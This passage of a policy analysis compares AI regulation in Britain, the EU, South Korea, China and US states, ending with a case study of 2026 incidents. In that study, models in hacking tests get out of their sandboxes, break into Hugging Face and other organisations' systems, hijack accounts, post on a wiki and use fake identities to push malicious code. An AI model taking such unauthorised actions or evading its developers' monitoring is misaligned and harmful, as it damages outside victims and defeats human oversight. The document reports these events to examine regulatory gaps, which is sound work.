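The fear is more plausible for the institute's early access to models, because developers grant it voluntarily. Constantin cites a report in *The Guardian* that officials worry the institute could lose this access if Britain created a new regulator. The Commons committee also worries about relying on voluntary access, but concludes that Britain needs a legal right to see the models. Its chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. A legal right would be more secure than voluntary access if developers valued the British market enough to comply,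 but nobody has tested whether they do.

#### A cybersecurity bill that may reach developers

Britain might still get some power over developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. In October the government said it was considering how the bill could deal with attacks by AI and with systems that escape human control. It was also looking at how organisations could report near misses, meaning incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

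The UK government proposed an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, with the detail to follow in secondary legislation. The commentator Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Its practical reach will depend largely on the secondary legislation. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

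### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Britain isn't unusual in relying on existing regulators. The August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues covers twenty jurisdictions, including Britain, the EU, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and Peru. The researchers chose the countries partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if its rules addressed a risk specific to such models. They then recorded every provision in four areas:

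- assessing risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause a serious disaster
- evaluating models or products, or checking claims about them
- banning particular uses or abilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

For each provision, they noted who had to act, how strong the obligation was and what happened to anyone who ignored it. They also recorded when a full search of an area found nothing. A Claude model proposed most of the entries, a researcher checked each against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every country. In total, they recorded 382 provisions from 101 documents, and 205 absences.

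Counting documents can mislead. Britain has 16, with 44 provisions, but only 12 of those provisions are binding. All 12 come from two statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

#### The sectoral share

Schwab and colleagues count a document as sectoral if it governs one field and includes some rules on AI. Of the 101 documents, 25 are sectoral. They come from ten jurisdictions and contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Financial services have the most provisions, with 21, followed by digital services (17), criminal law (12), elections (11), the courts (10), children's safety (9), health (8), cybersecurity (5) and competition (4).

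The quarter of provisions that count as sectoral includes some rules that apply across all industries and are narrow only in the harm they address. A criminal law against faked sexual images, for example, binds everyone.

Of the 97 sectoral provisions, 25 apply to developers. Only four of those 25 cover evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. Three come from Singapore's health authorities and one from Britain's competition regulator, and none is enforceable. The enforceable sectoral rules all apply to systems that a supervised organisation is already running.

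#### Why banks follow guidance

The five financial documents are all guidance or recommendations, and none creates a statutory duty. Yet 15 of their 21 provisions count as "enforceable soft law", meaning that the body that issued them has enforcement powers. These 15 provisions come from Britain, Israel, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and make up more than a quarter of all enforceable soft law provisions in the dataset. India's financial document contributes none because an advisory committee wrote it, not the supervisor.

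Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the relationship between a regulator and the firms it licenses. A financial regulator already has a list of the firms, speaks to them regularly and has a duty to prevent the harms its guidance describes. A bank that ignores the guidance can expect the regulator to ask about it at their next meeting. An expert who reviewed the Emirati findings said a licensed institution there would risk its licence by ignoring the central bank's guidance on AI. The regulator can therefore act without waiting for a new law. By contrast, Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years.

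Regulators outside finance can do the same. A Chilean expert said the national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. An interviewee said companies in Japan understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

#### Incident reports that nobody has to combine

The study also found that all twenty jurisdictions have an aggregation gap, meaning that no document requires anyone to combine incident reports across developers or compare failures in different models. Each duty to report an incident covers only what the reporting organisation itself controls. One provision calls for a supervisor to understand which models its licensed firms use, but it applies to a single sector and relies on voluntary reports.

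Existing financial law could provide a model for finding the common causes of AI incidents. Some rules on keeping banks running already require each firm to group its incidents for this purpose. Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent in any of the AI documents they reviewed. The triggers for reporting through existing channels also suit older problems, so an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however serious it is.

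As of the end of July, no jurisdiction in the study had a binding duty to report near misses, so Britain would be ahead of the other nineteen if it added one to the cybersecurity bill.

#### What the study can't measure

Schwab and colleagues coded what documents require. They didn't check whether companies file reports, whether regulators act on them or whether anyone is safer as a result. A provision counts as enforceable if its issuer has enforcement powers, even if the issuer has never used them. The explanation for finance's strength is plausible, but it rests on a few experts' accounts and on reasoning about regulators' powers, with no data on what banks did.

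The comparison with horizontal law has other limits. The researchers built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores best. They also left out laws that don't mention general-purpose AI or its particular risks, such as ordinary medical device law, which can keep a hospital's AI tool off the market. The study therefore understates what sector regulators can already do. It also excludes defence and companies' voluntary commitments, and it will soon be out of date.

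### Quick rules with a short reach

The study concludes that sectoral regulation is quicker and easier to enforce, but can't reach far beyond the firms a regulator already supervises. The evidence is strongest on reach, because reach follows directly from whom the texts bind. It is weaker on speed and enforcement, where most of the examples come from finance. Financial regulators tend to have more money and closer contact with firms than, say, the authorities responsible for schools. A country where nobody supervises hiring couldn't expect the same results from guidance to employers.

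Regulators can extend their reach somewhat through contracts. The Emirati central bank, for instance, wants banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers each year. This gives developers that want banks as customers a reason to cooperate, although a small bank has little bargaining power with a company that sells the same model worldwide.

British law goes further for finance. Under a 2023 statute, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical supplier to the financial system, which lets financial regulators make rules for that company directly. The power was designed with cloud computing in mind, but it could cover a model's developer if enough banks depended on it. Regulators would still have to tie their rules to financial stability. They might require a developer to plan for outages, but would have no obvious reason to ask whether its model helps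 people make biological weapons.

### China's separate rules and shared registry

China, which the study leaves out, regulates particular kinds of AI service instead of relying on each sector's regulator. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos or assign work to delivery drivers, took effect in March 2022. Rules on synthetic images, audio and video followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI services for the public in August 2023. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

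The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, leads on all of these rules and runs the algorithm registry. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithm and an assessment of the algorithm's security. Because several sets of rules share this registry, the agency didn't have to create a new filing system when chatbots became popular.

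The process for generative AI works much like premarket approval, because a developer has to pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Rules for one application can therefore affect how a company trains and tests its model, as long as the regulator can keep the product off the market.

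Other countries can learn only a limited amount from the Chinese system, because much of it serves political censorship. The first risks listed in the standard include content that incites people to overthrow the state. The generative AI rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. They therefore wouldn't apply to a model that broke out of its developer's tests, as some American models did in 2026. One powerful agency runs the registry, so the registry's success is weak evidence that a dozen separate regulators could share one.

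### South Korea's general law

South Korea chose a general law, which has applied since 22 January 2026. It covers both developers and companies that build AI into their services. Both must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and both have stricter duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions.

The law also sets up coordination that Britain has left mostly to guidance. The science ministry writes a national AI plan every three years, and a committee chaired by the president brings ministries together. Sector regulators keep their own laws, and a company that has taken equivalent precautions under one of those laws doesn't have to repeat them under the AI law. The EU did not adopt a similar solution for medical devices until its 2026 amendment.

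South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the study besides the EU whose legal duties depend on a property of the model itself. Its threshold is harder to meet than the EU's because a model must have taken at least 10^26 computing operations to train, ten times the EU's figure, and must also be state of the art and pose a serious enough risk. Developers must assess and manage the risks of such models. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether developers must also evaluate the models. Their summary says that only the EU makes this a binding duty for developers, but their detailed count includes an article of the Korean law.

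Korean enforcement is mild so far. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine would matter little to an American developer, while a bank has much more to lose by displeasing its supervisor. The general law applies to the developer, but the sector regulator may have more influence over the companies it supervises.

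The law also left out a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The only reporting provision the study found in South Korea is in voluntary guidelines for finance, which ask firms to tell their supervisor immediately about any AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system, even if it hasn't happened yet. This is stricter than the EU's approach to near misses. Hospitals and model developers had no equivalent when the study closed in July, although the government was consulting on a notice for developers of the largest models.

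## Laws aimed at frontier developers: California, New York, Illinois and Congress

Three American states have chosen a third structure, with laws that bind only the few companies that train the largest models, regardless of the field in which the models are used. California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year and amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template.

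### Who has to comply

Under all three laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

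A frontier developer of any size must publish a short report when it releases a model, listing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to do four more things:

- publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them
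- follow that framework
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company

The last duty applies to activity that the EU's AI Act may not cover, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

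These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control. If a criminal uses a model to write hacking software but runs the attack himself, the damage doesn't seem to count, however large.

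The table compares the main differences, drawing on the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
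| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

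New York's law was originally harsher, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the developer's unpaid share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, which is far less information than a chemical company has to send the EU to register a solvent.

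### Promises that the company writes for itself

Under all three laws, the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about risk, but none of the laws sets a minimum standard of safety or lets the state block a release. The Federal Trade Commission's privacy cases work in a similar way, and they have shown that it is hard to bring a case against a company that promises little. The state laws list ten topics that a framework has to address, so a developer can't leave out security or internal use, but it can still be vague about how much risk it will accept.

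Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence that future rules will need. This makes sense while experts disagree about what a safe framework contains, but the evidence will be reliable only if someone checks what the companies publish.

Illinois has gone furthest in checking whether developers comply. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on the company's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the framework requirements. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the auditor read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the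 law. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report.

The audit should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. It won't necessarily show that the framework is good, because an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with weak promises. The company also chooses its auditor, as the French maker of faulty breast implants chose its certifier.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that only just counts as large would pay at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue for a first violation, while the EU can fine a developer 3%. The main penalty sections of all three laws cover only large frontier developers. A start-up with billions in investment but few sales would have to report a critical safety incident, but those sections set no fine for failing to do so.

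### Incidents that nobody has to report

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. There are four kinds:

1. someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

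New York's earlier version tied safety incidents to a much higher threshold of harm, either at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Even now, only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is hurt.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for incidents that California's and the EU's rules would miss. They drew on public health, finance and aviation to write eight criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response. They applied these to ten cases, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Five cases warranted escalation, two warranted an alert, and three needed no international response. The difficult cases pointed to weaknesses in these rules.

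One weakness concerns near misses. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules anywhere that required companies to report them, although international aviation rules require investigators to examine them. In one near miss, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens. The harm was limited, but an attacker could have done much more with the same access.

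The laws also assess each incident separately. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, refers to "a single incident". At the peak of one episode, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. One image might count as moderate harm, but millions are a severe harm. The EU's AI Act mentions harm that spreads "at scale" but has no procedure for grouping cases, whereas EU financial law requires financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish combined figures on incidents every year, but developers only have to report incidents that individually meet the definition.

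Neither law treats irreversible harm as a reason in itself to escalate. Stolen weights are the clearest example, because a thief can copy them and nobody can get them back. Gomez and colleagues say that California requires death, injury or property damage before a theft counts, but they quote the definition in SB 53's whistleblower section. The definition behind the reporting duty omits property damage, so the gap is wider than they describe. A foreign state could steal a developer's best model, and SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was injured or killed. A company that has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

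Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that would always trigger escalation, such as theft of weights, help with weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Similarly, international health rules already require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, whether or not it has spread. Other harms have no single event to report. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers monitor the rate and report an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses, though developers would first have to agree on what to count.

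Ten cases are a small sample, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. The gaps are easier to confirm because they are visible in the wording of the laws.

That wording matters for incidents like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, when their models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Unless someone was injured or the damage was enormous, only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The developers would have to decide whether the models had deceived them, whether the tests were designed to provoke that behaviour, and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. A company could conclude in good faith that the incident fell outside the definition on any one of these points, and the state might never learn of it through its own reporting system.

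### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and define catastrophic risk much as the states do. These developers would have to publish frameworks, and could be liable for up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. A developer in violation for a month could therefore owe up to $30 million, far more than under the state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits twice a year.

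In return, the draft would preempt for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. The draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on labelling AI-generated content.

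Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. His worry is reasonable because the law would stop states from responding to new dangers in a field that changes within months. Obernolte and Trahan limited the risk by having preemption end after three years, but several generations of models could appear in that time.

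The Senate has considered stronger powers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill, first reported by Reuters, that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The value of the power to block models would depend on the burden of proof. For decades, the Environmental Protection Agency had the power to ban chemicals but rarely used it because it had to prove the danger first.

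Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed her own framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary on her framework for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law will help only if it preempts state laws, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. That argument is stronger for privacy than for frontier AI, because more than twenty states have passed privacy laws with different exemptions. The three frontier laws share their definitions and most of their duties, and the companies they bind can afford lawyers. A developer could meet all three deadlines for reporting incidents by following the shortest.

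The states have also prepared for a federal law. Each can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, though Illinois requires the federal rule to include independent audits.

Other proposals from 2026 include the FRONTIER Act and a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by September. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development than before but had no quick path to passing a law.

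By early December, Congress had not passed any of these proposals. Bills it hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote, so a law that overrides the states without adding strong federal duties is probably less likely now. President Trump can still veto a stricter law. Just before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, he signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

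### Regulating the company

The state laws apply only to companies that train a model above the computing threshold, and most of the duties then depend on the company's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base regulation on the company itself, for instance on its spending on AI research and development.

They argue, among other things, that some dangers come from a company's conduct and can't be found by testing a single model, and that training compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability. The state laws are open to the second criticism because they count the compute used for training but not for answering questions.

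A spending trigger would also cover well-funded start-ups that the states' revenue test treats as small, even before they release anything, when security may matter most.

Another advantage of supervising the company over several years is that it can lead the company to follow guidance that isn't legally binding. Banks follow such guidance because they expect their supervisor to ask about it. New York has put its AI office in the department that supervises banks and insurers, and has given the office power to make rules. The department can take away a bank's licence, but it has no comparable power over an AI developer.

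#### Thresholds that date

A computing threshold set in statute can quickly become too high or too low. Dangerous models will fall below 10^26 operations if developers learn to reach the same ability with less computing power, and ordinary models will rise above it if computing gets cheaper. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can move faster because it can designate a model below the EU's threshold. A spending threshold has the same problem, though inflation and budgets change more slowly than training methods.

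#### Developers outside the rules

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but it wanted to avoid burdening them in the meantime. Waiting is defensible if new dangers appear first at the largest developers, because the state then has some warning. The warning may be short, since competitors often match a leading model within months.

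A related gap concerns modified models. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used the required computing power. This exempts a hospital that fine-tunes someone else's model, but also a group that downloads a model with public weights and removes its safeguards.

On paper, the New York and California laws cover foreign developers. New York's applies to any frontier model that someone deploys or operates in the state, and California's has no express territorial limit. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no American office, and can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Regulating companies by their spending wouldn't solve this either, because it works best on companies with staff, customers and money within the regulator's reach.

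#### Everyday harms

The frontier laws do not help a loan applicant whom a bank's model rejects unfairly, or a patient who gets the wrong discharge instructions. The threshold for catastrophic risk is 50 deaths or serious injuries, far more than most AI failures will cause. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes mandatory reporting as narrow and fragmented, with most uses of AI not covered.

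Legislators left these harms out deliberately, and other laws cover some of them. The omission matters more when a federal bill would displace state protections. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, says states have already done far more for child safety and consumers than the Obernolte–Trahan draft would. The draft would leave state laws on the use of AI in place, which partly answers his complaint. But a state law requiring developers to train their models to be safer for children might count as regulating development rather than use.

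### Enforcement so far

California's law has been in force for almost a year, but outsiders can see little of how it works. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must produce summaries of whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymised, so readers may learn how many reports there were but not which companies had problems. A low number could mean that little went wrong or that the law's definition of an incident excluded most of what did.

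New York's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026) and Illinois's law both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York must publish its first report on incidents in 2028, and Illinois in 2029. The first compulsory audits also begin in 2028. Until then, nobody can say whether there are enough qualified auditors or whether they will criticise the companies that pay them.

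## One frontier model under three regulatory structures

Suppose a developer offers one frontier model to banks, hospitals and the public, and three things go wrong. First, an agent running on the model breaks into an outside company's computers. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. Break-ins of this kind happened several times in 2026. Second, a user gets help from the model towards a biological weapon. Third, millions of people get wrong medical advice from it.

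### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had meant to seal the tests off from the internet, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released, also took part.

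Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It alerted the authorities, according to IAPP, and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first statement that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

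In late May, a team inside OpenAI had already seen an agent use an improvised message board and get onto the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May.

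OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. The models didn't have to escape, because a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them with internet access, although Anthropic had told them they had none. In the worst case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. Anthropic had found all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

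The UK AI Security Institute discovered its own incident sooner. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

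Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew about it. This makes it seem unlikely that the attack was a stunt by the developers to show off their models, which Pinsent Masons reports some commentators suspected.

More cases emerged in September. Researchers discovered about 18,000 posts that OpenAI agents had left on a disused German-language wiki over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Other researchers published details of a May attack on RubyGems, a software distribution service, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when. The filing date matters because the incident happened in the spring, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue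 delay".

Victims, outside researchers and the organisations running the tests discovered these incidents. No regulator found any of them first.

### The three risks compared

In the table, "sector regulators" means existing authorities acting under their ordinary powers, as in Britain. The horizontal law is the EU's AI Act, and the frontier-developer law is California's SB 53. The answers would be much the same under New York's and Illinois's laws.

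| Risk | Structure | Who assesses it before release | Who gets a report | Who can order a change | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an agent | Sector regulators | Nobody | The victim's regulator, in some cases | The victim's regulator, but only at the victim | The developer's conduct |
| | EU AI Act | The developer | The AI Office, if the incident is serious | The Commission | Possibly, tests of unreleased models |
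| | SB 53 | The developer, including for internal use | The state, if the incident fits one of four definitions | Nobody directly; the attorney general can sue over a broken framework | Most break-ins that injure nobody |
| Help with a biological weapon | Sector regulators | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers the model for testing | Nobody | Nobody at the developer; other authorities control pathogens and laboratories | The model's ability to help |
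| | EU AI Act | The developer | The AI Office, by the time of release | The Commission | Downloaded copies and models the Commission hasn't identified as risky |
| | SB 53 | The developer | The public gets a summary; the state hears of harm | As for a break-in | Plots that fail or that police stop in time |
| Wrong medical advice | Sector regulators | The maker and usually a regulator or certifier, if the product is a medical device | The device regulator, on the same condition | The device regulator, on the same condition | General chatbots |
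| | EU AI Act | Probably nobody | The AI Office, if the developer links the advice to serious harm | The Commission, if it can show a breach or a systemic risk | Scattered harm that nobody traces to the chatbot |
| | SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nearly all of it |

#### Whether the EU's law covers a laboratory break-in

Some lawyers think the July incidents fall under the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future ones.

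GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, which supports a duty to report. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better claim to the exemption, even though that model did most of the damage.

The definition of a serious incident is another obstacle. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stealing test answers and some passwords doesn't clearly fit any of these. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice fits better because companies that sign its safety chapter promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

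The exemption is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders when a company releases it. In these tests the models were more dangerous before release, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that come with the public versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. One can reasonably argue against requiring companies to report every failed experiment, since that would overwhelm the AI Office with paperwork and might discourage testing. A duty to report only when a model reached an outsider's systems without permission would avoid most of that burden.

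The Commission can order changes, but the process is slow. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Normally it first holds a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could prevent another attack but not stop one in progress, which Hugging Face's own staff and software had to do.

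#### Why California received no compulsory report

California said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, stronger bill instead of vetoing it. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

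Authorities could still investigate under other laws. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the attack by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and a group of state attorneys general. California and three other states are also running their own inquiries. General powers therefore reach a developer that no AI law requires to report, but only after the damage and with a lot of duplication.

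Nguyen and colleagues also warn investigators against treating the agents as the culprits. If the inquiry is about what a "rogue" model did, the company can present itself as another victim. They want investigators to examine what managers decided and how they designed the test environment. OpenAI's own account supports this approach, because it shows that staff saw warning signs in May and the company ran the tests again in July.

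Politicians without a legal right to information have had to ask for it. In a letter that Rep. Casar's office published, members of Congress complained that Anthropic hadn't given them everything they requested about its three incidents. They also pointed out that the earliest had gone undetected for about three months.

#### Help towards a weapon

The risk of biological weapons is the strongest reason to place duties on the developer. A health regulator that inspects how hospitals use a model would have no reason to check whether the model can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. By the time the police find a plot, the same help may be available to everyone with access to the model.

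Most governments still act late. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions apply to how people use a system nearly four times as often as to what the system can do. Almost every body that evaluates models, including Britain's institute, lacks the power to act on its findings.

Under both EU and California law, the developer does the assessment. The main difference is that the European Commission can order a change if it disagrees. Neither law gives the authorities a clear right to be told about a near miss. If a model gave useful help to a would-be attacker whom the police arrested before anyone was hurt, SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report, and the EU's definition of a reportable incident also depends on harm.

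Sector rules still matter here because an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as instructions. Controls on laboratories and dangerous pathogens therefore give some protection when a model's safeguards fail, and they are the only protection against a downloaded model whose safeguards someone has removed.

#### Wrong advice to millions

Medical device regulators know how to test whether a product recognises a stroke or a blood clot, and they can take a bad product off the market. But they don't regulate general chatbots that give medical advice, because the makers state that these products aren't intended for diagnosis.

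The EU's definition of a serious incident includes harm to health that a system causes "directly or indirectly", which could cover a person who dies after a chatbot tells him to stay at home. But the developer would have to learn of the death and connect it to the conversation. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the definition's vague terms. It is also unclear whether the Commission could treat many separate mistakes as a systemic risk. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* lists the four systemic risks named in the Commission's guidance: help with biological attacks, loss of control, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation.

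SB 53 gives patients almost no protection, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover bad medical advice. Even if it did, a thousand people each delaying going to hospital would count as separate incidents, each below the threshold.

### Proposals that combine the structures

#### Central criteria, existing agencies

In a 2023 plan for the Brookings Institution, Alex Engler proposed that Congress set common criteria for especially consequential algorithms. Existing agencies would apply the criteria in their own fields, with new powers to demand information and write rules.

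This would close some coverage gaps and many enforcement gaps. If the criteria covered health advice, for example, the Food and Drug Administration could regulate a chatbot that gives such advice, whatever the developer says the product is for. The agencies' work would overlap little as long as each kept to its field, although several might ask the same developer for the same documents.

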